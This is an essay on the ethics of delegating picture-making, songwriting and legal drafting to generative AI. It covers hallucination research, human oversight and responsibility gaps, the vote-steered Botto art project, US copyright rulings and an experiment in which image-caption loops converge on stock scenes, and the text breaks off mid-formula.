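# The ethics of delegating art, music and legal drafting to generative AI

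## What is delegated when a machine writes, paints or composes

A generative system is a program that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in existing works. Familiar examples are ChatGPT, which writes text, and Midjourney, which makes pictures from written descriptions. People use such systems to make pictures they exhibit and songs they release. Some also use them to draft court orders, regulations and arbitral awards (rulings by private judges whom the parties to a dispute appoint). This drafting is quasi-judicial work, meaning that it settles or shapes people's legal rights. Delegation means giving a system a task that a person would otherwise do, including some of the choices within it.

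*Art and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Hermerén, recounts several public quarrels over art made with AI. Jason M. Allen, a game designer, won first prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made in Midjourney, and critics called the award a threat to artists everywhere. Allen replied that he had broken no rules. A fan sent the singer Nick Cave a song that ChatGPT had written in Cave's style, and Cave called it "a grotesque mockery of what it is to be human". In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy*, by the French collective Obvious, for 432,500 dollars and named an algorithm as its sole author. Such disputes are partly factual, because people disagree about which choices the person made and which the system made.

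### How a system produces a text, a picture or a song

Developers build a text system in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large body of text through a program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text, and they adjust the program's internal numbers until its estimates fit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting base model as an approximation to the distribution of the training text, or a record of which strings of words are common and which are rare. In post-training, the developers refine the base model, for example with people's ratings of its answers.

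A user then types a request, called the prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It produces a court order the same way it produces a limerick. No step in this process checks whether a sentence is true. Some products add a search engine or a database of judgments to supply the model with real documents, but the answer is still generated in the same way.

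Image systems learn from pictures labelled "face", "dog" or "landscape", for example, and extract what pictures with the same label have in common. The Belamy portrait came from a generative adversarial network, in which one program produces pictures, another classifies pictures as generated or real, and each improves in response to the other. Many later systems use diffusion. During training, developers cover pictures with random specks, and the program learns to remove them. To make a new picture, it starts with only specks and removes them step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Some song generators cut recorded sound into short coded pieces and predict the next piece, much as a text model predicts the next word. Others start with noise and remove it, as diffusion image systems do.

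### Why fluent output can be false, or merely typical

Hallucination is invented content that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different, plausible title, and none had the right title or year. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent may likewise get a plausible but false answer.

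Their explanation begins with pretraining. Imagine a sorting task in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of error when it generates text is tied to its rate of error when it sorts:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| the number of plausible errors, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays the two corrections are small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns that help it sort correct spellings from errors. It can't work out a birthday missing from its training text, because birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once,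 the base model should be expected to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. This holds even when the training text contains no mistakes.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance. The same paper argues that the usual tests discourage this, because most of them give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know, just as a student who answers every question outscores one who leaves blanks.

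Some kinds of invention may be avoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references to books and articles, since such references tend to appear more than once. By the same reasoning, a model should be less likely to invent details of a famous judgment than of an obscure order that nobody has cited. Hallucinations have also become less common, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a release for an international review of AI risks. It is less clear how much of this decline is due to training on people's ratings. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such training reduced hallucination, but *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) calls its effect debated. The 2026 paper also reports that models may judge a claim by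 whether it occurred in their training text and neglect the premise that the user supplied. This matters a good deal for legal drafting, where that premise is the case file.

Output can also be ordinary, even when it is accurate or has no facts to get wrong. A system fitted to existing works tends towards what is common in them. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The proofs concern language, so they are at most suggestive for pictures and songs, but designers of art systems have worked on the same problem. Marian Mazzone and Ahmed Elgammal, whose work Hermerén quotes, trained their program AICAN on 80,000 images from five centuries of Western art. The training penalised both pictures that strayed too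 far from the art in the collection and pictures that fitted an established style, with the aim of producing novelty within limits the designers set.

### Degrees of autonomy

Every prompt leaves details out, and the system fills them in. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrated this with a generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, the prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, or the clothes under its robe. The picture also contained a stray human hand. The Office concluded that copyright protects such output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Rearranging or modifying the output can count towards that, but prompts alone do not. The Office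 based its view of prompts on "current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025), so better ways to control the output could change its conclusion.

As with the cat's breed, somebody or something has to choose which facts come first in a draft order, which of two precedents gets a full paragraph, and whether a witness "said" or "claimed".

Autonomy here means the share of the choices in a task that a system makes without a person approving them. The following invented examples show different degrees of autonomy.

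| Degree | A picture | A song | A court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system suggests | A painter asks for ten colour schemes, then paints the canvas herself | A songwriter asks for rhymes and keeps two | A judge asks for a list of the disputed points, then writes the order |
| The system drafts and a person rewrites | An illustrator repaints most of a generated scene | A producer keeps a generated melody and records new words over it | A clerk rewrites a generated draft against the case file |
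| The system drafts and a person approves | A user picks one of four generated pictures and exhibits it | A label hears a finished track and releases it | A judge reads a finished draft and signs it |
| The system publishes unless stopped | A program posts a new picture every hour until its owner switches it off | A program uploads a new track every day until its owner intervenes | A system issues routine payment orders unless an official blocks one |

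Each row covers a wide range of cases. Artists who work with image programs may choose the input pictures, adjust the algorithm and select from the output. Hermerén also measures what the user did by the precision of the instructions, the number of rounds and the amount of later editing. The third row is the least stable because a judge may sign a draft after spending two hours on it or only two minutes, and the judge who spends two minutes has in practice moved most of the way to the fourth row.

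Autonomy in this sense does not imply free will. Hermerén borrows the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between self-organisation, which lets a program adapt and surprise its programmer, and human freedom, which involves plans, motives and reasoning about alternatives. He finds only self-organisation in image programs. In *Between Puppet and Actor*, Sun and Gualeni (2025) place current systems between a puppet, which moves only as its operator moves it, and an actor, who interprets somebody else's script.

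### Oversight, control and responsibility

Human oversight means that a person can check, change or stop what a system produces, and actually does so. For example, an editor who looks at every generated illustration and can reject any of them is exercising oversight.

The European Union's AI Act specifies the power people must have over the systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of sensitive areas includes criminal proceedings and democratic processes, but not art or music. The Act's rule on oversight, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

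That tendency is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A clerk who has found forty generated summaries correct, and so only skims the forty-first, shows it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that researchers documented the bias in aviation long before language models existed, and have since studied it in medicine, the military, hiring and public administration. Its causes are partly technical and partly psychological, social and organisational. The two authors see a mismatch in the law on this point: Article 14 places the duty to enable awareness on the company that provides the system, but the overreliance happens in the office that uses it, under that office's deadlines and habits. Proof is difficult too. To show that a reviewer deferred too much, one needs to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided,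 and for many decisions nobody knows that. (Experiments on human reviewers come up with the arbitration case.)

A person can therefore be part of the process and control very little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) discusses this problem mainly in relation to weapons, where a human "in the loop" might only press a button when a light goes on. The paper sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. A judge has this kind of control over a drafting system if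 a change in the evidence would change the draft, and if she knows where the system tends to fail and accepts the order as her own.

A system can produce good results without tracking the relevant reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs contained it. A drafting system could similarly produce the right outcome in most cases by relying on the length of each side's brief.

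Tracing can fail even when everyone means well. In the paper's military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. As a result, no single person both knows the limits and accepts responsibility. A software vendor and a busy court could easily divide knowledge and responsibility in the same way. The paper recommends the concept for activities that put basic rights at stake, which include much legal work but little songwriting. It also says that meaningful control does not make a use good, since a person in full control can pursue a bad end.

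A responsibility gap arises when a system causes harm and nobody seems fairly to blame. Matthias (2004) gave the idea its classic statement in *The responsibility gap*. He argued that an operator can ordinarily learn from the manual what a machine will do, and takes on responsibility by using it accordingly, while the manufacturer answers for defects. Machines that go on learning after they leave the factory disrupt this arrangement because neither party can predict what they will do. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. A similar gap would arise in law if a tenant lost her home because a generated order contained an invented fact, and the judge had trusted the vendor, the vendor had warned the court to check,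 and the clerk had had no time to do so.

Matthias rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert verify everything. He considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and argues that this remedy fails because nobody would need the program if an expert were available for every case. Courts that use drafting systems because they are short of staff are in a similar position, although they do have a judge. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps are real and how much they matter.

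Drift is slower than any of these failures. Outputs gradually move away from the instructions or from accepted norms without anyone deciding that they should. For example, a court might let one generated paragraph on legal costs stand, then find it in most of its orders a year later. The court would then have a local rule that no judge adopted. Automation bias contributes to drift because each small change looks acceptable to a reviewer who compares it only with the last one.

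### What each practice expects of its work

Accepted norms are the standards people in a field use to judge its work. These standards differ enough between art and law that the same output can succeed in one and fail in the other.

People value originality and expression in art and music. Sun and Gualeni describe a classical account of authorship in which an author deliberately produces certain aesthetic effects and takes part in the work voluntarily. They conclude that current AI systems are not authors on that account, but they also think the account needs to change. Artists have long worked with chance and assistants, and people disagree about how much of a work the named artist must have made.

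A judge must give reasons based on the facts of the case and the law. The losing party should be able to read why she lost and, where the law allows it, appeal against those reasons. Arbitrators work under rules the parties have agreed to, but the parties still expect a decision based on their own evidence. A regulation binds people who never took part in any case, so it also needs public authority and public reasons. The body that issues it must have the legal power to do so, and the people it binds must be able to examine and contest the reasons for it.

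So a ballad can include an invented event, but inventing one in a court judgment is a serious fault. Typical output is disappointing in a painting but often welcome in law, because judges are supposed to treat like cases alike. It becomes dangerous when a legal draft treats an unusual case as a standard one.

### Four questions for every case

The cases range from an art project to national legislation, and the same four questions apply to each.

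1. Who agreed to the delegation? The person who switches the system on has agreed, but listeners, litigants and citizens may not have. Much depends on disclosure, which means telling an audience, a party or the public that a system made all or part of a work.
2. Who checks the output? A rule may name a reviewer, and the reviewer may or may not have the time, the knowledge and the source material to find a mistake.
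3. Who answers for it? Somebody may have to correct the work, explain it, pay for the harm or accept a penalty, and these duties can fall on different people.
4. Which norms apply? A generated song may have to meet a streaming service's rules as well as its listeners' idea of music, and a generated order has to meet the law of procedure whatever software produced it.

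## Botto, an image-making system steered by votes

Botto is a program that generates pictures, puts some of them to a weekly online vote and sells the winner at auction. The German artist Mario Klingemann designed it and launched it in October 2021 with the software collective ElevenYellow. By March 2026 its pictures had brought in more than 6 million dollars, according to *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it’s not even human* (Chung and Holland, 2026). The project calls Botto a "decentralized autonomous artist", a label that plays down the people involved. At a conference covered by Fortune (2025), Klingemann also called it an "inverse cyborg", a "machine augmented by humans", which treats those people as part of the machine.

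### Two earlier works

The painter Harold Cohen began writing his drawing program AARON in the early 1970s and worked on it until he died in 2016. He coded rules for drawing, such as how to close a shape or how an arm joins a body, rather than training the program on other people's pictures. A drawing machine then carried out the code. Cohen could not predict a particular drawing, but the rules were his, and for years he coloured many of the drawings by hand. Domus' *AI has been creating art since the 1970s* (2025) calls Botto AARON's "worthy successor". The two projects share an ambition, but nobody wrote rules for what Botto's images should look like.

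The collective Obvious was less directly involved in making its picture than Cohen was in making his. According to Kurir's *Prvo delo generisano veštačkom inteligencijom prodato na aukciji velike međunarodne aukcijske kuće*, Obvious trained a program on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th century to make the Belamy portrait, which Christie's sold in 2018 for about 40 times the estimate. The picture has a mathematical formula in place of a painter's signature, but people gathered the training portraits, picked one result, printed it and framed it. Obvious also used code that another artist, Robbie Barrat, had published online, and the formula did not credit him.

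### From prompt to sale

An algorithm assembles Botto's prompts from random words and phrases. The founders added a few prepared prompts at the outset, but since then the project has banned direct human guidance of the pictures except through votes. Work runs in 13-week periods. If a period has a theme, the software adds it word for word to the end of each prompt. These details come from Botto's own documentation, which is also the basis of most outside accounts.

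Several image generators, which have included versions of Stable Diffusion and Kandinsky, turn the prompts into pictures that the project calls fragments. The project does not train the generators further, so that they cover as many styles as possible. A new generator starts by supplying 15% of the pictures that voters see. Its share then rises or falls with its popularity, and it drops out if its share stays below 5%.

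Botto's *Creative Reasoning* describes a newer, slower method. The software first writes a "hypothesis" for a session, for example by connecting a few random words to the theme. It then generates a picture, scores it on measures that include composition, "Populist Appeal" and "AI Slop Detection", and revises the prompt. It repeats these steps until the result is good enough or, typically, until it has made ten pictures. This method supplied a sixth of the voting pool when the project introduced it.

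Next comes the taste model, a program that predicts how the community would vote and picks 350 new pictures a week. It also mixes in some that look unfamiliar. Klingemann hoped this would keep Botto from becoming repetitive or "just trying to please", as he put it in *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event*. (Image systems that run without any people can converge on a few stock scenes.)

Voters still see the same number of pictures, but the system now generates many more. Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein (2022), in *Botto*, reported 4,000 a week, of which voters saw about one in eleven. Yu and Wohl (2026), in *Who Chooses the Artwork?*, report up to 70,000 a week, and at that maximum voters see one in 200. (Chung and Holland give 70,000 a day, but the project's own documents also count by the week.) The taste model therefore rejects far more pictures than the voters do, although it learned its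 preferences from the voters.

The voters belong to BottoDAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an online group whose members hold digital tokens and use them to vote on rules and money. BottoDAO has more than 28,000 members, of whom about 5,000 are active. A voter sees two pictures at a time and picks one. Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* sets out the arithmetic: each token that a member locks up for the whole week gives one voting point, and anyone who logs in without tokens gets 100 points. Once voters have seen a picture more than ten times, its score is

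score = (unique votes ÷ views) × 100

The pool holds 1,050 pictures. The site shows high-scoring pictures 80% of the time and low-scoring ones the other 20%, so a picture that does well early gets more chances to win. Each week the picture with the most points goes to auction and the 349 with the fewest points leave the pool.

The winning image becomes an NFT, a blockchain record that registers ownership of a digital file, and goes on sale at the online auction house SuperRare. SuperRare keeps 15%. The rest goes 50% to BottoDAO's treasury, 40% to voters and 10% to a trial rewards scheme, according to Botto's *Auction*.

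Votes make some features of prompts more likely to recur, and they are also used to retrain the taste model. The project limits the power of money in this training by counting 500 votes from separate people for more than 2,000 from one person. The sale price plays no part in training, but it may still influence the result indirectly because voters share the proceeds. Klingemann and colleagues wrote that the original reward scheme encouraged people to vote for pictures that would sell for high prices.

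### The choices people still make

Over the years BottoDAO has handed more of the process to the software, mostly by voting on numbered proposals called BIPs.

| Choice | Earlier practice | Position by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theme of a period | The software proposed ten and voters picked one | The software picked "Collapse Aesthetics" itself, the first time it had done so |
| The 350 new pictures voters see | Taste model | Taste model |
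| Winner in an ordinary week | Most voting points | Most voting points, with a trial of a parallel choice by the software |
| Last work of a period | No thirteenth work in the second year | Taste model, with voting suspended |
| Published description | Voters picked from five to ten generated texts | The software picks |
| New image generators | Token holders voted | Klingemann may add them within published limits |
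| Budgets, exhibitions, minimum price | Token holders vote | Token holders vote |

The change to the descriptions removed a human check. The project had asked people to choose the descriptions because language models could produce foul language. In *BIP-76*, MannyBotto (2025) argued that the models had become reliable enough to make this check unnecessary, but listed "occasional mismatches in tone or meaning" as a remaining risk. No one voted against the proposal. Yu and Wohl still describe the older arrangement, as does some of the project's documentation.

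A year later, MannyBotto's *BIP-96* proposed a trial in which the software would name its own favourite from the top 20 each week and publish a reason. The proposal passed in May 2026, again without opposition. During the trial, the picture with the most points would still go to auction, and token holders would have to vote again before the software's choice could replace theirs. Each of these two steps has a recorded vote, so the change is not drift. But members who agree to each step may never vote on whether they want the process that the steps create together.

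Voting power is also uneven. BottoDAO's *BIP-95* pointed out that a large holder could put every point on one picture and "effectively decide the weekly mint", the choice of which work is sold. It proposed a cap of 100,000 points per picture for each account. At the token price that Chung and Holland reported in March 2026, enough tokens to reach that cap would have cost less than 6,000 dollars. The cap failed, with 62.2% of the vote against it (MannyBotto, 2026). Votes on proposals are also weighted by tokens, so large holders were voting on a limit to their own power, and the result doesn't show how many people opposed it.

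Klingemann has a role that cannot be bought with tokens. He is the only person who works on the AI part of the code, and he adjusts how votes affect the learning. The project calls him Botto's guardian and says he uses this access to keep people from interfering. Outsiders have limited means of checking this. Yu and Wohl note that the project has not fully disclosed how the taste model scores pictures, and that outsiders can inspect the votes on proposals but not the weekly votes on art.

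People also keep the project solvent. Its first picture sold for about 325,000 dollars, but in 2025 winning pictures drew bids from about 2,000 to 208,000 dollars. *BIP-83 (D): Yield Generation on Idle Assets* (hudsonsims.eth, 2025) reported that the treasury held about 2.8 million dollars in October 2025 and that running costs were about 85,000 dollars a month. MannyBotto's *BIP-93* then proposed a minimum price of one ether, the currency of the auctions, to protect the work's perceived value in "a slow market cycle". Holders approved it in March 2026 with 51.2% of the vote. At about 2,000 dollars per ether, a year of weekly sales at that minimum would bring the treasury about 44,000 dollars, or about half a month's costs. Klingemann has described Botto as a machine that earns the money that "keeps it alive", but in a weak market it also depends on savings, special projects and people's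 willingness to keep paying.

One of those projects was an installation at the Art Basel fair in Hong Kong in March 2026. Token holders had approved a budget of 150,000 dollars and a division of any revenue, both set out in MannyBotto's *BIP-91*. Cameras picked visitors out of the crowd, software interpreted their facial expressions, and a picture on a screen changed in response. The visitors got a claim to a share of the revenue. Chung and Holland mention this payment but not whether the visitors agreed beforehand, which is a separate question.

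### Who is the author?

One view is that an author is whoever answers for a work and can defend or regret it. The philosopher Sherri Irvin defended a version of this view in *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* (2005), which deals with artists who copy existing images almost unchanged. Irvin argues that these artists, unlike forgers, are authors because they bear ultimate responsibility for the aims they pursue in a work, whereas the practice of forgery sets the forger's main aims. A test based on making new marks would not distinguish the two. The artist's responsibility is also why an audience can sensibly ask what the work means.

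Botto's pictures come with first-person texts that look like explanations, and the 2026 trial adds a published reason for each of the software's choices. In the process the project documents, however, a language model writes several descriptions of a finished picture and another program keeps those that fit the image, so a text may suit the picture without explaining how it was made. The newer method's hypotheses are more likely to explain a picture, because they come before it and shape it. But even an accurate explanation doesn't make the program answerable for the picture, since the program has nothing to lose if the picture wrongs somebody.

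A similar problem came up when the Costa Rican artist Allanweird credited a ChatGPT persona called Rocket as his art partner. *The A.I. an artist calls his brother questions its credit* (Schrader, 2026) reports that the persona's answers to a reporter included a warning that its byline could mislead. The warning is reasonable, but a person would have to make any change to the byline.

The opposing view is that choosing among outputs is itself authorship. Its best-known precedent is *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917 under the name R. Mutt. An unsigned defence at the time argued that it did not matter whether Mutt had made it by hand, because "He CHOSE it." Photographers who keep one frame out of hundreds rely on the same idea. Yu and Wohl apply a version of it to Botto. They place authorship in the whole procedure that filters pictures and recognises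 one as the work, and call the resulting agency "distributed but asymmetrical" because the voters choose only from the pictures the software lets through.

The difficulty with this second view is identifying who chose. If choosing makes an author, Botto's authorship changes from week to week. Duchamp picked one object and meant to exhibit it, whereas Botto's voters repeatedly pick the better of two pictures, and their combined votes determine the winner. In an ordinary week, perhaps nobody set out to make that picture the work. When one large holder settles the result, there is a clear chooser, who may be thinking mainly of the resale price. In the thirteenth week, the taste model selects the picture, and people influence the result only through their earlier votes.

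There is also a case for treating the designer as an author. *Pathway to Future Symbiotic Creativity* (2022) argues that creativity in generative art may lie more in the process than in the final pictures, so whoever designs the process contributes to the art. Klingemann fits this description well. Simon Hudson, who runs the project with him, told Verse that Klingemann had worked for 25 years on "replacing himself in the creative process". Pursuing that aim for so long is an artistic choice, and he can be asked to defend it. Klingemann is therefore a plausible author of Botto the project on both this view and Irvin's. It is harder to call him the author of each picture, since he has tried to avoid deciding what any of them looks like.

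Buyers know that a machine made the picture, and many presumably want it for that reason. They may know less about the coders, organisers and voters behind it, which is why credit matters here. The usual worry about disclosure is the reverse, that buyers won't know a machine was involved. Klingemann and colleagues themselves warned in 2022 that presenting a machine as an agent can obscure "the large human role in the system" and reduce the credit that people receive.

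### Who answers for a picture that copies or offends?

Botto's rules slightly reduce the risk that a winning picture will copy an illustrator's composition. They exclude existing photographs as starting images and require a vote before Klingemann can add a generator trained narrowly on one artist's style. But the permitted generators still learned from enormous collections of other people's work. (The discussion of generated songs covers those people's consent.) The newer method compares each picture with the most similar ones in Botto's own archive, so it can reveal when Botto repeats itself but not when it copies someone else's work.

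Voters choose which of two pictures they prefer, and few of them could recognise a copy of a little-known illustration. They may still be liable for it. The law firm Wilson Elser (2022) warned that misplaced trust in the originality of a member's work could have serious legal consequences for a DAO "and its individual members". The firm was writing about human artists, but an infringing picture from a program creates a similar problem, because American copyright law does not require proof that the infringer meant to copy. The members' liability would depend largely on how a court classed the organisation. Klingemann and colleagues described the legal framework for this kind of shared ownership as future work.

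The buyer has the weakest connection to the wrong because they had no part in making the picture, though a buyer who learns of the copying and still prints and sells the picture is responsible for doing so. Klingemann understands the system better than anyone and can change it, which meets much of the tracing condition for meaningful human control. BottoDAO has the money and receives half of the auction proceeds. Klingemann could fairly be asked to explain the fault and repair the system, and BottoDAO to compensate the illustrator. Neither duty requires anyone to have intended the picture, so it seems the project could close this gap in responsibility by agreeing in advance who does what.

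Responsibility for offence is harder to assign. At the Hong Kong fair, Klingemann joked that he was there to hold Botto's "virtual hand" and make sure it didn't offend anybody. Asked about ground rules for the images, he said he was not too worried, and that only an AI's claim to be an artist might offend people. He may be right about most of Botto's pictures, but a vote measures what the voters like, and the people a picture demeans may not be among them. Provocation is also an accepted part of art, and an artist who provokes is usually there to defend the work. If a Botto picture mocked a religious group, each voter could say they had only preferred it to the picture beside it.

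### How US law answers

American copyright law does not recognize machines as authors, but it is less settled on whether the people who use them qualify. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court relied on the wording of the Copyright Act as a whole. The Act gives ownership to the author as soon as the work exists, measures the length of protection by the author's life, passes some rights to a surviving spouse or children, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. A machine cannot own anything, die, leave a family or sign, so the court concluded that "author" in the Act means a human being.

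Thaler also claimed that he was the author because he had built and run the program. The court declined to consider this argument because he had not raised it before the Copyright Office. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his appeal, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The case therefore did not settle how much a person must contribute when a machine does most of the work.

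The Copyright Office had addressed that question in its January 2025 report, which found that prompts alone are not enough for copyright protection. Some people had argued that a user who keeps one result adopts it as their own, much as a painter might keep an accidental splash. The Office disagreed. It compared repeated prompting to rolling dice again, which gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over them, and it likened choosing among those results to tending a garden. But in early 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image Kent Keirsey made by combining many generated fragments. The protection covers how he selected and arranged them.

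Jason Allen is challenging the Copyright Office's position on prompts. He said he used at least 624 of them to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, the picture that won at the Colorado State Fair, before editing the result with other software. The Office asked him to give up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. He refused, and in September 2023 its review board rejected his application. A year later he sued in federal court in Colorado, arguing that his series of prompts expressed his own artistic vision and that Midjourney was his tool. The suit was still pending when the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's case.

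Under these rules, Botto's pictures seem to have a weaker claim to copyright than Allen's. Nobody writes the prompts, the project forbids retouching, and the voters choose among the results, which the Copyright Office compared to gardening. The project asks that a generator's terms allow BottoDAO to hold "full copyright" in the pictures, but those terms can only pass on rights that exist. If there are none, a buyer owns the NFT while anyone in the United States may copy the picture. The editors of a book can still own copyright in their selection and arrangement of pictures. Two named curators chose the pictures for *Neurealism*, a book Botto published in 2025.

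### Why copyright does not settle the ethical question

Copyright determines who may stop others from copying a work. The reasons in *Thaler* concern property, lifespans and heirs, and they don't bear on who deserves praise for a picture or who owes an apology for it. The law itself separates authorship from credit and blame. When an employee makes a work as part of the job, American law usually treats the employer as its author, though the employer may never have seen it. A picture with no legal author can still infringe someone else's copyright, and a court will then look for a person or organisation to hold liable.

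Legal answers also vary by country. Britain's 1988 copyright law treats the person who makes the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work's creation as its author. Under that law, Klingemann or BottoDAO would have a reasonable claim to a picture that has no author under US law, but their moral relation to the picture is the same in both countries. Similarly, winning his copyright case would not show that Allen deserved his prize. Whether he did depends on the fair's rules and what he told the judges.

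An illustrator who finds her composition in a Botto picture may want money, which copyright law may get her. She may also want someone to admit the copying, explain it and withdraw the picture. Withdrawal is difficult because the project records each work's title and description on a blockchain, where it cannot simply delete them. An admission has to come from a person. Botto's rules set out in detail who may vote, who may change the code and who gets paid, but they don't name anyone to admit copying.

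## An experiment in which image systems ran without people

Botto still relies on voters to steer it, but Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) left people out in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*. They connected a program that draws to a program that describes pictures and let the two run for 100 rounds. They did this 700 times, starting from very different sentences. The runs ended in a small set of stock scenes, among them stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms, which the researchers call "visual elevator music". This is a case of drift, since nobody chose these scenes or decided to drop the original subjects.

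### How the loop worked

Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, turned a sentence into a picture. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, then described the picture in 50 words or fewer. That description became the next prompt and was the only information passed from one picture to the next.

A third model wrote the starting sentences, each at most 30 words long, from random lists of words. A search program kept 100 of them and tried 2,000 times to replace the least unusual one with a sentence less like the others. One of the resulting sentences described a prime minister poring over strategy documents and trying to sell the public a fragile peace deal. Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reproduces the publisher's account of the run that began with that sentence. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, the 34th a classical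 library, and the 100th a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes.

The researchers ran each sentence at seven "temperatures", settings that determine how often LLaVA picks a less likely word, for a total of 700 runs in the main experiment. The paper reports another 640 runs with other models. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) instead gives roughly 1,000 runs.

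### How similar the results were

To compare two descriptions, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. They then calculated the cosine distance between the lists:

distance(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two lists. The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and about 1 when the texts have little in common. After 100 rounds, the descriptions were about 0.85 from their starting sentences at the lowest temperatures and nearly 0.87 at the highest. The 100 starting sentences, chosen to be unlike each other, were about 0.90 apart on average. So the final descriptions were almost as different from their own starting sentences as the starting sentences were from each other.

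After about 20 rounds, the change from one round to the next levelled off at 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones. The loop kept varying the scene but stayed close to it.

The researchers counted the scenes by sorting the final descriptions with k-means, which divides items into however many groups the user requests. They chose the number beyond which extra groups improved the fit only slightly. All 700 descriptions together gave 12 groups, while the descriptions from a single temperature mostly gave 15 to 20. Hintze and colleagues take this as evidence that runs at different temperatures end in the same scenes. That would explain why pooling the runs added no groups, but not why it reduced their number, so 12 is best treated as a rough figure. Some groups are also broad, such as one that covers domestic scenes and food and another that covers dramatically lit landscapes and animals.

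All these measurements compare descriptions, and the paper leaves readers to judge the pictures themselves by eye. The pictures look alike in mood and subject, but the abstract's phrase "nearly identical visuals" is too strong for a set that includes both sports scenes and cathedrals.

### Other models, longer prompts and longer runs

More randomness made successive descriptions differ more, but the runs still ended in the same kinds of scene. The researchers also tried every pairing of four image generators with four describing models, running each pair 40 times, and the pictures again converged on a few similar groups. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much a description changed per round, while the choice of generator accounted for only 0.2%. A remedy is therefore more likely to be found in the describing step than in the drawing step. Two of the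 generators were versions of Stable Diffusion and at least two of the describers were versions of LLaVA, so the test was narrower than one with 16 pairs of unrelated models.

The evidence on longer prompts is weaker. According to the publisher's release, the runs also converged from longer, more elaborate starting prompts. But in the paper's discussion of its limits, the researchers say they could not tell whether longer descriptions slowed the drift. They tried a newer generator that accepts much longer descriptions, but found that distances between long texts are not comparable with distances between short ones.

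Some runs continued for 1,000 rounds. The scene from around round 100 usually kept coming back, though a run occasionally jumped to a different stock scene several hundred rounds later. Nobody analysed these long runs systematically. Hintze said it was unclear whether some scenes are more stable than others or whether everybody ends up, as he told a reporter, "in Paris or something".

Other loops have behaved less uniformly. In *Mimesis and Machinic Agency*, Negueruela del Castillo, Neri and Ballesteros Zapata (2024) built a loop from an older version of Stable Diffusion and a program that describes pictures in keywords. Some runs settled on a theme, while others kept moving between ideas. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures were generally very similar from the second round onward. Quick settling seems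 common, but it may depend on the program that describes the pictures.

### Why the pictures converge

Each round can lose information when LLaVA leaves details out of its description and when Stable Diffusion XL fills the gaps with what was common in its training pictures, as with the breed of the Copyright Office's cat.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an unusual detail, such as the prime minister's documents, survives each round with probability 0.9 and never returns once it is gone. The probability that it survives 100 rounds is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003.

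Common motifs are different because the system can put them back. Let r be the chance that a motif missing from one picture appears in the next. If the motif is in the current picture with probability p, its probability for the next one is

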